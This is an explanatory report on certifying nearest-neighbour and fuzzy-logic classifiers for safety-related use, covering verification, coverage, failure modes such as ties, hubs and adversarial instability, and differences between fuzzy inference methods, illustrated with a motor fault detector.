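# Certifying fuzzy-logic and nearest-neighbour classifiers

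## What it takes to certify a classifier

A classifier is a program that takes a description of something and assigns it one label from a fixed set. Engineers use classifiers, or would like to, in aircraft, trains, cars and factory machines, where a wrong label can injure someone. An authority certifies a component when it formally accepts, on stated evidence, that the component is fit for a safety-related use. The usual methods of producing this evidence were developed for software that people write line by line, and they suit nearest-neighbour and fuzzy-logic classifiers poorly, even though both run on very little code.

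In a fault detector on an electric motor, a sensor on the housing records vibration, a small computer reduces the recording to a few numbers, and a classifier labels the bearing healthy or faulty. *Fault analysis on deep groove ball bearing using ResNet50 and AlexNet50 algorithms* includes a test of a nearest-neighbour classifier on a similar task with five labelled conditions. Accuracy averaged about 95.6 per cent and ranged from 88.9 to 100 per cent for individual conditions.

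The percentage only partly shows whether a detector like that is correct. The program may still have a bug that the test recordings did not trigger. The motor in the plant may vibrate differently from the ones that supplied the data. The plant's owner probably cares much more about missed faults than about false alarms, but an average combines the two.

### The two kinds of classifier

A nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) stores labelled examples and gives a new input the most common label among the k stored examples closest to it. With k = 3, it labels a reading "fault" if the three closest stored readings are labelled "fault", "fault" and "healthy".

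A fuzzy-logic classifier uses if-then rules, such as "if vibration is high and temperature is high, then fault", whose conditions can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. A membership function sets the degree to which a reading counts as "high", and the classifier combines the rules' conclusions, weighting each by how true its conditions are.

### The terms

A specification states what a component must do, precisely enough that someone can check whether the component does it. "Detect worn bearings" is too vague to check. "Label every reading above 11 millimetres per second a fault" is a partial specification, because it doesn't define the label for lower readings.

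Verification checks the component against its specification, for example by testing whether the detector outputs "fault" for readings above 11. Validation checks that the specification fits the real need, for example by finding out whether some bearings seize while still vibrating at 6. These definitions are common, but there are others. A textbook chapter, *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, sets out those in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, which defines validation as confirming that a product meets the requirements for a specific intended use. The chapter objects that neither term then covers software that meets its specification but acts wrongly in a situation the specification left out. This gap matters a great deal for classifiers, because people use them precisely when they can't write down the right answer for every input.

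For the same reason, classifiers often lack a test oracle, a means of telling whether a test output is right. A tester can check the 11-millimetre rule by looking at the number, but may have to take the motor apart to check whether a bearing is worn. *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) uses an older term, "non-testable programs", for such software, which people wrote to find an answer they didn't already have. An automatic oracle would help with large test campaigns, but *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a largely industrial working group, points out that for many learned tasks such an oracle is hard to build without using machine learning again.

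Some properties, such as stability, can be checked without an oracle. A classifier is stable at an input if it gives the same label throughout a stated region around that input. Suppose the sensor reads 6.0 and can be off by 0.2 either way. The detector is stable at that reading if every reading from 5.8 to 6.2 gets the same label. A classifier is robust at an input if it is stable there and the label is correct. A broken detector that labels everything "healthy" is therefore stable at every input, but robust only where the bearing is healthy.

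Usage varies, so it is worth checking which of the two a paper means. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, call a prediction robust if it stays the same no matter which training examples, up to a set number, are removed as possibly corrupt. This is a kind of stability over a range of possible data sets instead of a range of readings. They prefer a definition without the true label because that label is often unknown in practice.

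Soundness and completeness describe the methods that check such properties. A sound method never certifies a false property, and a complete one certifies every true property. Neither is enough alone, because a method that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. In the work of Li and colleagues, trying every possible set of removed examples would be both sound and complete, but it would take too long to be practical. Their quick first check is sound but incomplete, so any prediction it certifies is guaranteed, but a prediction it doesn't certify may or may not be stable. Their full tool then searches for a counterexample, a concrete case in which the property fails, and reports it if it finds one. For small changes to the input itself, *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) describes earlier kNN certifiers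 as sound but incomplete and presents one that is sound and complete.

For certification, soundness matters more than completeness. An incomplete method costs money because it fails to certify some good classifiers, but an unsound method can put a false statement into the safety case.

### How engineers check conventional software

Aviation has one of the strictest certification routines, and Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain its logic in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. Developers write down requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and derive tests from the requirements. Then they run the tests and measure how much of the code was exercised. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains a function that nobody asked for. Tests against requirements show that the intended functions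 work, and coverage gives some confidence that the program contains no unintended ones.

The coverage needed depends on how bad a failure would be. Statement coverage, the weakest measure, requires only that every line run at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a fragment of code that does one thing if x is above 1 *and* y is 0, and another if z is 2 *or* y is above 1. The single input x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 runs every line. It would still do so if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first condition, so the test would not catch that mistake.

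The most critical aircraft software therefore has to meet a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "A or B", three tests are enough: only A true, only B true, and both false. In general, a decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Some decisions in avionics code have 36 conditions. If those are 36 separate inputs, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

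The field still works this way. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) treats traceability and structural coverage as central to certification under the current aviation standard, DO-178C. This approach is worth the effort for ordinary software because its behaviour depends largely on which branches it takes, so if it takes the right ones for the right reasons, little else can go wrong.

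### Why coverage is weak evidence here

The kNN program inside the fault detector loops over the stored examples, computes the distance from each to the new reading, keeps the k nearest, counts their labels and returns the most common. Classifying a single reading runs nearly all of this code. Even the one interesting decision in the loop, whether an example is closer than the farthest one kept so far, will usually come out both true and false during one reading. With a second test for tied votes and perhaps a third for faulty input, coverage reaches 100 per cent.

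Suppose somebody then relabels one stored example from "fault" to "healthy", in a part of the range that no test covers. The code is unchanged, and the same tests still pass and exercise the same lines, but readings near that example may now get the wrong label. The tests would still pass if a hundred examples were relabelled, as long as they were all outside the tested parts of the range.

A fuzzy-logic classifier has the same problem in a different part of its design. Its engine is generic code that evaluates the rules one after another and blends the results, and the same code could control a washing machine. The rule base (the full set of rules) and the membership functions make the classifier a fault detector. Writing each rule as its own line of code doesn't help much, because the engine typically evaluates every rule on every input, including rules whose conditions hold to degree zero,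 so one test covers all the lines. Reversing the conclusion of one rule, or moving the point where "high" begins from 7 to 9, doesn't change the coverage figure.

Delseny and colleagues, who include kNN in their survey, argue that data essentially determine a learned component's behaviour, so most inputs run the same code and instruction or branch coverage adds little. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, likewise describes code coverage as seldom a demanding criterion for learned models. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) cite a finding that one randomly picked input achieved 100 per cent code coverage of a neural network.

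The obstacle to certifying these classifiers is where the learned part sits, rather than learning itself. Coverage tools count branches, and a stored example or a membership function isn't a branch. A decision tree also learns from data, but it learns a set of branches, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) notes that branch coverage and MC/DC apply to trees directly.

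Coverage can instead be measured on the data, by requiring that every stored example serve as a neighbour in some test, or that every rule fire. For a small rule base this takes little effort and is surely worth doing, since otherwise some rules may go unexamined. But Delseny and colleagues doubt that covering each parameter is feasible or even useful for learned components, because behaviour depends on all the parameters together. In kNN with k = 3, for example, three stored examples together decide each label, so tests can use every example once and still miss most of the groups of three that decide a label somewhere in the range.

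Tracing is also difficult, because a single stored example doesn't implement any particular requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to non-determinism, arguing that tracing assumes the same input always produces the same output and that a trained neural network breaks this assumption. That can't explain the difficulty with these two classifiers, because once the developers freeze the examples or the rules, both normally give the same label for the same input. The paper's other argument, that no design document leads from the requirements to the particular values that training produced, applies much better.

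Fuzzy rules are an important partial exception. A rule that an engineer wrote by hand reads almost like a requirement, and a reviewer can trace it to one. Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, build on this with a hybrid of neural network and fuzzy system, constrained so that people can describe its behaviour in meaningful expressions and argue for its safety analytically. The advantage shrinks when an optimiser tunes the membership functions, because the optimiser then sets what a word such as "high" means, although the rule reads the same.

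Aviation practice has a category for data that alters what a program does, the parameter data file, and requires verifying all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple parameter sets and impossible for a large neural network. It is probably practical for a dozen fuzzy rules over two inputs. A kNN store is harder to place. Anyone can read a single entry, unlike a neural network's weights, but the sets in Li and colleagues' experiments run to 60,000 examples, too many for anyone to work out what they jointly imply by reading them.

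### Three questions inside the word "correct"

It is clearer to ask three separate questions than to ask whether the detector is correct: does the code implement the algorithm, does the fitted classifier (the code together with its examples or rules) have some stated property, and is that property the one the application needs?

**Does the code implement the algorithm?** Ordinary software verification methods, including coverage, remain useful for answering this question. For example, a programmer may forget to square a difference in the distance formula, and no theorem about nearest neighbours would reveal the mistake. As Xie and colleagues remark, a formal proof of an algorithm's quality doesn't guarantee that a program implements it correctly. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, that computers round their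 results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum. In a kNN program, this could swap the order of two stored examples at almost equal distances and occasionally change the label.

Valot and colleagues, most of whom work at Airbus Helicopters, follow draft aviation guidance under which developers first check the properties of the trained model, then check that the version on the target computer reproduces it. The two versions don't always have to match exactly. Suppose the requirement allows a numerical output to be off by at most 5 units, and the trained model is never off by more than 3 on the test data. Then the embedded version can differ from the trained model by up to 2 units and still meet the requirement on those data. If the trained model is already off by as much as 5 units, the embedded version has to match it exactly.

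**Does the fitted classifier have the stated property?** The property might be that no reading above 11 gets the label "healthy", or that the label stays the same within 0.2 of some reading. Correct code doesn't guarantee either property, because a single mislabelled example can break both. Conversely, a program with the wrong distance formula may still label every reading above 11 a fault. The code and the property therefore need separate checks, but a proof about the mathematical classifier applies to the device on the motor only if the code matches the mathematics.

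**Is it the right property?** Somebody chose the figure of 11 and assumed that the sensor is never off by more than 0.2. If the true error is 0.5, even a flawless proof of stability within 0.2 does not guarantee that the classification is stable. Analysing the classifier alone cannot expose this mistake; it takes knowledge of sensors and bearings. Specifying everything in advance is not a realistic solution either. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, think it unlikely that anyone will ever formalise every specification for a complex autonomous system.

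A program can implement its algorithm correctly and still give results its user wouldn't want. Xie and colleagues tested the kNN program in Weka, a widely used machine-learning package, and found no violation of any property that kNN must have. But when several labels tie for the most votes, Weka returns whichever comes first in its list, so reordering the labels can change the prediction. They don't count this as a defect, since the program has to return something. For the motor, which has five possible conditions, listing "healthy" first would mean that a tie between "healthy" and a fault goes to "healthy", which the owner probably wouldn't want.

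## How a nearest-neighbour classifier decides and how it goes wrong

Developers of a kNN classifier choose the stored examples, the features that describe them, a way of measuring distance and a value of k. Together with a rule for ties, these choices fix the label of every possible input. The program then works as follows:

1. Store the labelled examples. Each is a list of numbers (the features) with a label.
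2. Scale the features, so that one measured in large numbers doesn't swamp the others. A common way is to subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation. New inputs must go through exactly the same scaling.
3. Compute the distance from the new input to every stored example.
4. Take the k examples with the smallest distances.
5. Count their labels and return the most common one.
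6. Break any ties, either between examples at the same distance or between labels with the same number of votes.

Most programs use some version of the Minkowski distance. For an input x and a stored example z, it is

D(x, z) = (Σᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where the sum runs over the features. Setting p = 2 gives the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and p = 1 gives the Manhattan distance, which simply adds up the differences. As p grows, the result approaches the largest single difference.

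### A worked example

Suppose a detector stores three examples with two features each: (1, 1) safe, (2, 1) safe and (4, 3) fault. It uses Euclidean distance and k = 1, so it gives a new reading the label of the nearest example. For a reading of (3.2, 1.5), the distance to the second example is √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3, and the distance to the third is √(0.8² + 1.5²) = 1.7. The first example is farther away than both, so the second is nearest and the detector outputs "safe".

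Multiplying the second feature by 0.1 throughout, as a change of units might, changes the two distances to about 1.20 and 0.81. The classifier then answers "fault", although the motor has not changed. Any factor below about 0.63 has this effect, so the scaling needs as much scrutiny as the examples. If the scaling is computed from the data, one extreme value in a feature can inflate that feature's standard deviation and shrink its influence on every later decision.

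A reading of (3, 2) is exactly √2 away from both the second and the third example. A program that scans the list in order and replaces its best candidate only when it finds a strictly closer one returns "safe". Reversing the list changes the result to "fault". *Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search with Recall Guarantees Using Graph Spanners* (Li, Shetiya and colleagues, 2026) breaks such ties by record number, which makes the answer reproducible but no more likely to be right.

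Ties can be common, depending on the distance measure. With Manhattan distance, every reading whose first feature is above 4 and whose second is below 1 is equally far from (2, 1) and (4, 3), so the tie rule decides the label of a whole corner of the input space. Rounding features to whole numbers also produces many ties.

The choice of k matters just as much. With k = 3, this detector labels every input "safe", because all three examples always vote. The same can happen with a larger set of examples when faults are rare and k is large.

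### Cells and jumps

With k = 1, each stored example has a Voronoi cell, which is the region of inputs closer to it than to any other example. Together, the cells fill the whole input space. In the example, the border between (2, 1) and (4, 3) is the line where the two features add up to 5. The border between the two safe examples has no effect on the label.

The two features of the reading (3.2, 1.5) add up to 4.7, and the reading lies about 0.21 from the border. At (3.4, 1.7) the label is already "fault", and the classifier gives no warning in between. Dividing the second feature by ten turns the border into an almost vertical line where the first feature is about 3, which is why the original reading moved to the other side.

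When k is greater than 1, each cell belongs to a set of k examples instead of a single one, and the label is constant within the cell. There can be very many such sets, which is one reason exact proofs of stability take so much computation.

Any classifier that uses more than one label must change abruptly from one label to another at some boundary. A person chooses the boundary in a hand-written rule such as "fault above 11 millimetres per second", but in kNN the boundaries depend on the stored examples, and with more than two or three features nobody can check them by drawing the cells.

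### The Cover and Hart bound

Some errors are unavoidable. If one in ten motors with a certain reading has a worn bearing, the best answer for that reading is "healthy", and it will be wrong 10 per cent of the time. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier could achieve, averaged over all inputs. Cover and Hart (1967) proved that, as the amount of data grows without limit, the error of the nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1 approaches a value at most twice the Bayes error. For two labels and a Bayes error of R, the exact bound is 2R(1 − R).

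With unlimited data, the nearest example has practically the same reading as the new motor, so its label is effectively that of another motor drawn with the same odds of being worn. The classifier errs when one of the two is worn and the other isn't, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. Using more neighbours lowers the error to about 12.2 per cent for k = 3 and 10.7 per cent for k = 5. Cover and Hart assumed some conditions on how the data are distributed, but *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) showed that these are unnecessary.

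The bound gives no guarantee for a finite dataset, because it doesn't specify how much data is enough, and no general theorem could. If there are a million equally likely readings and a coin toss fixed the true label of each one in advance, the Bayes error is zero, because the reading determines the label. Yet a classifier with 1,000 stored examples has to guess on at least 99.9 per cent of the readings, and on average it gets nearly half of all readings wrong. Real bearings aren't like this, because similar readings usually come from similar bearings. But somebody has to establish that fact about bearings separately, because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

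Adding a stored example can increase the classifier's expected error. Suppose that one motor in ten is faulty and always reads 0, while healthy ones read anything from −1000 to 1000 with equal probability. The expected error of the rule with k = 1 is 18 per cent with one stored example and 19.1 per cent with two.

### Wrong labels, gaps and irrelevant features

With k = 1, a single mislabelled example gives the wrong label to its whole cell. If a technician had entered (2, 1) as "fault", the reading (3.2, 1.5) would have been classified as "fault" too. With k = 3, two correctly labelled neighbours can outvote the mislabelled one, but where the vote was already two to one, mislabelling one of the two in the majority changes the result.

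Collecting more data doesn't remove the error caused by noisy labels if k stays the same. *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces* (2026) shows this for the related task of predicting a number. In its example, the response is +1 or −1 at random, so the right prediction is always 0. Averaging k neighbours then gives a mean squared error of exactly 1/k, however many examples are stored. If the responses contain no noise, the prediction converges to the right answer even with k = 1.

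A different kind of error occurs where examples are scarce. The program has to go far from the input to find k neighbours, and the odds of a fault may be different there. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes the region where one can be reasonably confident that kNN agrees with the best possible classifier. In that region, the k neighbours are close enough to the input, and the odds around it favour one label clearly enough. A detector's developers usually have plenty of recordings of healthy motors and few of failing ones, so the neighbours are most likely to be too far away when a motor is failing, which is when the owner most needs a correct answer.

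Irrelevant features make the classifier less accurate because the distance formula counts every feature, even those unrelated to faults. Suppose one useful feature is 0 for healthy motors and 1 for faulty ones, and 100 useless features take random values between 0 and 1. The useful feature adds 1 to the squared distance between a healthy motor and a faulty one. The useless features add about 17 on average, but this typically varies by about 1.8 either way from one stored example to the next, so the nearest neighbour is determined mostly by chance.

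One remedy is to learn the distance from the data. Hastie and Tibshirani (1995), in *Discriminant Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification*, estimate locally which directions separate the labels and adapt the neighbourhoods accordingly. Domeniconi, Peng and Gunopulos, in *An Adaptive Metric Machine for Pattern Classification*, pursue the same aim with a different statistical measure. Both papers note that kNN assumes label odds are constant within a neighbourhood, which fails when there are many features and limited data. These methods may well improve accuracy, but they make certification harder because the distance is itself learned. Dropping features that an engineer knows to be irrelevant does not add this difficulty.

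### Many dimensions and hubs

Even useful features can cause trouble if there are enough of them, because the distances between points become too similar. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, plot 10,000 distances between random points from a bell-shaped distribution. In 3 dimensions the distances vary widely relative to their size, but in 300 dimensions most are around 25 and none is below 20. This happens because a squared distance is a sum with one term per feature, and over hundreds of independent terms the large and small ones mostly cancel out.

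*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same pattern for bell-shaped, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data, with the ratio of the nearest distance to a typical one approaching 1. But the absolute difference between the nearest and farthest distances doesn't vanish. *Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025) derives that it tends towards a constant that depends on the number of points and not on the number of dimensions.

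Adding sensors can still make the classifier less stable. If each sensor can be off by some small amount, the largest combined shift grows with the square root of the number of sensors, while the gaps between distances stay about the same size. Errors too small to notice in any single sensor may then together change which example is nearest.

The second effect of many dimensions is that some stored examples become neighbours of far too many inputs. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call these points hubs. They generated 10,000 random points and counted how often each one appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. In 3 dimensions the counts were spread almost evenly around their average of five, with a skewness of 0.121 (zero means symmetrical). The skewness rose to 1.541 in 20 dimensions and 5.445 in 100, because a few points had very high counts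 and many had almost none. For points from a bell-shaped distribution it reached 19.2.

Nielsen and colleagues explain how hubs arise. When all points are about equally far apart, a point slightly closer than the others to the centre of the data is also slightly closer to nearly every other point. It therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of many points, even though it is only slightly closer to them than other points are.

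The paper on *scikit-hubness* (2019), a software package for reducing hubness, notes that hubs may spread their labels too widely, while other points, called antihubs, never turn up as neighbours. In a fault detector, one mislabelled hub can therefore corrupt the answers to a large share of inputs, and an example of a rare fault, recorded at great expense, may have no influence on how any realistic reading is classified. An antihub still has its own cell, but hardly any inputs fall into it. Counting how often each stored example serves as a neighbour takes little computation and would show a reviewer which labels to check first.

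How much hubs affect a given detector has to be measured. Features in real data usually depend on each other, so the data have fewer effective dimensions than columns. One of the 50 real datasets studied by Radovanović and colleagues has 216 features but only about 8.5 effective dimensions, and its skewness (for ten neighbours) is a modest 0.83. Across all 50, the number of features and the skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62, so the risk rises with the number of features, but less steeply than in random data. Hubs pose little risk to a detector with two or three features.

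### Search that misses a neighbour

Computing the distance to every stored example is slow when there are millions of them, so large systems search approximately. A popular method, HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), builds a graph by linking each example to some others nearby. A search starts at a fixed entry point, repeatedly moves to a linked example closer to the input, and then explores the area where it ends up. It can miss a true neighbour if no short path of links leads there. According to *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), the search usually reaches the right area but often returns only some of the true neighbours, because the graph lacks the necessary links.

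Engineers tune these systems by average recall, the share of true neighbours that the search returns, averaged over many queries. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned several indexes to an average recall of 0.99 for the 100 nearest neighbours, but between 5.0 and 19.2 per cent of ordinary queries still fell below 0.99. When the queries came from a different distribution than the stored data, and the indexes had been tuned without examples of such queries, between 51.4 and 99.6 per cent fell below 0.99. After five rounds of updates, each replacing a tenth of the data, the share of queries below 0.99 rose from 13.5 to 22.3 per cent for one index.

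A query can miss the 0.99 mark by a single neighbour, and one missing vote in 100 changes the label only if the vote was close. With k = 1 or k = 3, a single miss can easily change the label. Loh and Lee listed the five most common tags among the results of each search, which is similar to classification, though they didn't test classifiers. Approximate search changed that list for up to 27 per cent of queries.

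Good results on typical data don't rule out bad cases. In *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, Indyk and Xu (2023) constructed datasets on which HNSW and two similar methods need time proportional to the size of the dataset to reach reasonable accuracy, so they save little over checking every point. They also proved a guarantee for the slower-to-build version of DiskANN, but only for data with few effective dimensions and only for finding approximately nearest points.

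Loh and Lee offer a search method that limits the probability of low recall for every query, provided that the queries and updates don't depend on the method's internal random numbers. It took about 2.5 times as long per query as HNSW tuned for average recall. For most safety-related uses, exhaustive search is simpler. With 60,000 examples of 784 features each, it takes about 47 million multiplications per input, which an ordinary processor does in a fraction of a second. The safety case also doesn't have to justify an approximate search.

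### An answer at any distance

The algorithm does not check whether the nearest neighbours are close to the reading. Given a reading of (100, 100), perhaps from a broken cable, the detector in the worked example outputs "fault" because (4, 3) is the closest of its three examples, at a distance of about 136. The output is the same as for a reading right next to a stored fault.

The share of votes doesn't show whether a reading is far from the data, because three distant neighbours can agree as well as three close ones. The stability of the label doesn't show this either. The reading (100, 100) is at a distance of about 138 from the border between "safe" and "fault", so its label is far more stable than the label of any reading near the data, and a proof of that stability would be correct.

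A variant of kNN lets every example within a fixed radius vote. If there are none, the program can refuse to answer. As Radovanović and colleagues note, hubs don't arise when a fixed distance defines the neighbours. However, the radius is another number that somebody has to choose and justify, and one that suits a dense region may contain no examples in a sparse one.

### Why a fixed k becomes unstable as data grow

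Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, proved that a detector can become less stable as its owner adds recordings. Stability here means how far an input can move before its label changes. The paper calls this "robustness", and uses "astuteness" for what this report calls robustness.

Their first result is that, for a fixed k, if both labels have some chance of being right at an input, the distance that input can move without changing the predicted label shrinks to zero as the dataset grows without limit. This holds when inputs are spread continuously and the probability of each label changes gradually from place to place.

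In a region where one motor in ten is faulty, with k = 3, the probability that at least two of three neighbours are faulty is 2.8 per cent. If 160 spots around a reading are far enough apart that each has its own three neighbours, the chance that at least one is labelled "fault" is about 99 per cent. With more data, neighbours are closer together, so the same 160 spots fit into a smaller area. With enough data, any area around the reading, however small, will therefore contain a patch labelled "fault". The proof in the paper uses a spot where all k neighbours share the unlikely label. Such spots are rarer, but the argument is the same.

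Accuracy tests hardly reveal the problem, because the patches cover only a small part of the region. In this example the error settles at 12.2 per cent, close to the unavoidable 10 per cent. Someone who keeps adding field recordings and leaves k at 3 may see accuracy hold steady while smaller and smaller changes to an input become enough to change the classifier's decision.

The second result is that stability returns if k grows at least in proportion to √(dn log n), where d is the number of features and n the number of stored examples. The vote then includes so many neighbours that, with high probability, the share of each label is close to its true probability around every possible input at once. No patches remain, and the classifier agrees with the best possible one except near the points where the best one's label changes. For accuracy alone, k can grow as slowly as one likes, provided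 it grows without limit and becomes a vanishing share of n.

Wang and colleagues consider the required k too high for practical use, and sample calculations support this. Ignoring the theorem's constant, which could make k even larger, the formula gives a k of about 430 for two features and 10,000 examples. For one of their own experiments, which used 2,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, it gives about 3,450, which is more than the number of stored images. They left open whether k has to grow this fast.

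For practical use, they propose keeping k = 1 and cleaning the data instead. The method keeps every example whose label clearly agrees with those of many neighbours and with everything close by. It then removes as few of the other examples as it can so that no two remaining examples with opposite labels lie within a chosen distance of each other. Under direct attack, the cleaned classifier was more accurate than the alternatives on two datasets with few features, at every attack strength tried. On the digits, it did slightly worse against weak attacks and better against strong ones. These experiments measure resistance to particular attacks, which is weaker evidence than a proof for a given input. Later methods can provide such proofs.

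More recent theory explains why smoothing matters so much. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) let an attacker shift every input by up to a distance r and bound how far the resulting error exceeds the Bayes error. For any two-label classifier, this excess is at most the sum of two terms and at least half that sum. The first term is the classifier's excess error without an attack, and the second is the probability that an input lies within r of a change of label. Scattered patches add little to the first term, but each has its own border and so adds to the second.

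Zhang and colleagues' own classifier isn't kNN, but it also averages over nearby examples. To keep borders short, it has to average over a region much wider than the attack. If the odds change at a limited rate and the attack size r is 0.01, the region's width is on the order of √r, or 0.1. Averaging this widely can blur real detail, and Zhang and colleagues prove that for some attack strengths no method can have the best possible rate for both ordinary error and error under attack.

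## How a fuzzy-logic classifier decides and how it goes wrong

A fuzzy-logic classifier stores no examples. Its developers choose labels for each input, such as "low" and "high", along with the membership functions and the rules, or let a program learn some or all of these from data. The classifier then handles an input as follows:

1. Compute the degree to which each reading belongs to each of its labels.
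2. Compute every rule's firing strength from the degrees of its conditions, usually by multiplying them or by taking the smallest.
3. Combine the conclusions of the rules, giving more weight to those with a higher firing strength.
4. Turn the result into a class, for example by comparing it with a threshold.

### Four rules and one formula

Suppose a detector has two inputs, vibration (a) and temperature (b), both scaled from 0 to 1. The degree to which a reading is "high" is its value, and the degree to which it is "low" is one minus its value, so a vibration of 0.3 is 0.3 high and 0.7 low. Four rules cover the combinations of high and low, and the last column gives their firing strengths for a = 0.3 and b = 0.6.

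| Vibration | Temperature | Rule's output | Firing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| low | high | 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| high | low | 0.2 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| high | high | 1 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |

The detector averages the rules' outputs, weighted by firing strength. This gives 0.42 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.288. The detector reports a fault at 0.5 or above, so it labels this input "healthy".

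For each input, the degrees of "low" and "high" add up to 1, so the four firing strengths do too. Writing out the weighted average for any a and b gives

0.2(1 − a)b + 0.2a(1 − b) + ab = 0.2a + 0.2b + 0.6ab.

The classifier consists of this formula and a threshold, and it is exact and deterministic. Changing one input changes the output by at most 0.8 times as much, so if each sensor reading is off by up to 0.05, the output moves by at most 0.08. Such errors therefore can't change the label when the output is below 0.42 or at least 0.58.

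### What happens between the rules

Each of the four rules is easy to read, but it is harder to tell from them what happens when a reading is partly low and partly high. For example, when the vibration is 0.4 and the temperature is 1, the vibration is more low than high and the temperature is fully high, so the low–high rule fires most strongly, with strength 0.6. Its output is only 0.2, so a reviewer would probably expect the label "healthy". But the high–high rule, whose output is 1, also fires with strength 0.4. The result is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52, and the detector reports a fault.

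At full temperature, the label changes at a vibration of 0.375. This number follows from the rule outputs, the membership functions and the threshold together; nobody chose it, and it appears in none of the rules. Raising the low–high output from 0.2 to 0.3 would move it to about 0.29. The owner may want an early alarm on a hot motor, but someone has to calculate the boundary to know it is there.

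In *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025) measured how complex a short list of fuzzy rules can be. They rewrote fuzzy classifiers as ordinary rules for separate regions, with one fuzzy rule prevailing in each region, without changing any label. In a small example, three fuzzy rules with one condition each became six ordinary rules. For a vehicle classifier with 18 features, 10 fuzzy rules became 1,024 ordinary rules, or 372,944 if each had to apply to a simple box of values. The number of fuzzy rules was a poor guide to the number of ordinary rules, since two classifiers that both had five fuzzy rules needed 16 and 63 ordinary rules.

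### Mamdani, Sugeno and strongest-rule systems

The detector above is a Sugeno system, in which each rule's conclusion is a constant or a linear function of the inputs. MathWorks' documentation page *Mamdani and Sugeno Fuzzy Inference Systems* gives the output as the weighted average Σwᵢzᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ is the firing strength of rule i and zᵢ is its conclusion. If the conclusions are constants, the output lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Linear conclusions have no such limit, so a reading far outside its normal range can produce an absurd output.

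In a Mamdani system, each rule's conclusion is a label, such as "risk is high", with its own membership function on the output scale. The program cuts off or shrinks that function according to the rule's firing strength, merges the results of all the rules into one shape, and usually returns the position of the shape's centre of gravity. Mamdani and Assilian introduced the method in 1975 to build a controller from the rules of experienced human operators, and it still suits rules that people write by hand.

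Using the centre of gravity can keep the output from reaching the top of its range. Suppose risk runs from 0 to 1 and has the same two labels as the inputs. If only a rule concluding "high" fires, the shape is a triangle rising from 0 to 1, and its centre of gravity is at 2/3. This is the highest output the system can produce, so with a threshold of 0.7 it would never report a fault, however bad the readings.

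Developers sometimes convert a Mamdani system to a Sugeno system, which runs faster. As MathWorks explains, the conversion keeps only the centre of each output label and discards its shape. Outputs near the threshold can then cross it, so test results for one version don't automatically apply to the other.

A classifier can also skip the averaging. In a strongest-rule system, the rule with the highest firing strength decides the class alone. In a voting system, each class gets the sum of the firing strengths of its rules. Suppose the high–high rule stands for "fault" and the other three for "healthy". The same rules then give different labels depending on the method:

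| Vibration, temperature | Weighted average | Strongest rule | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 1.0 | fault | healthy | healthy |
| 0.6, 0.6 | healthy | fault | healthy |
| 0.7, 0.7 | fault | fault | healthy |

The label can even depend on how the classifier computes "and". With both readings at 0.65, multiplying the degrees gives a weighted average of 0.51, which counts as a fault, while taking the smallest degree gives 0.46, which does not. Therefore, a specification that lists the rules and membership functions but not these choices leaves some labels undetermined.

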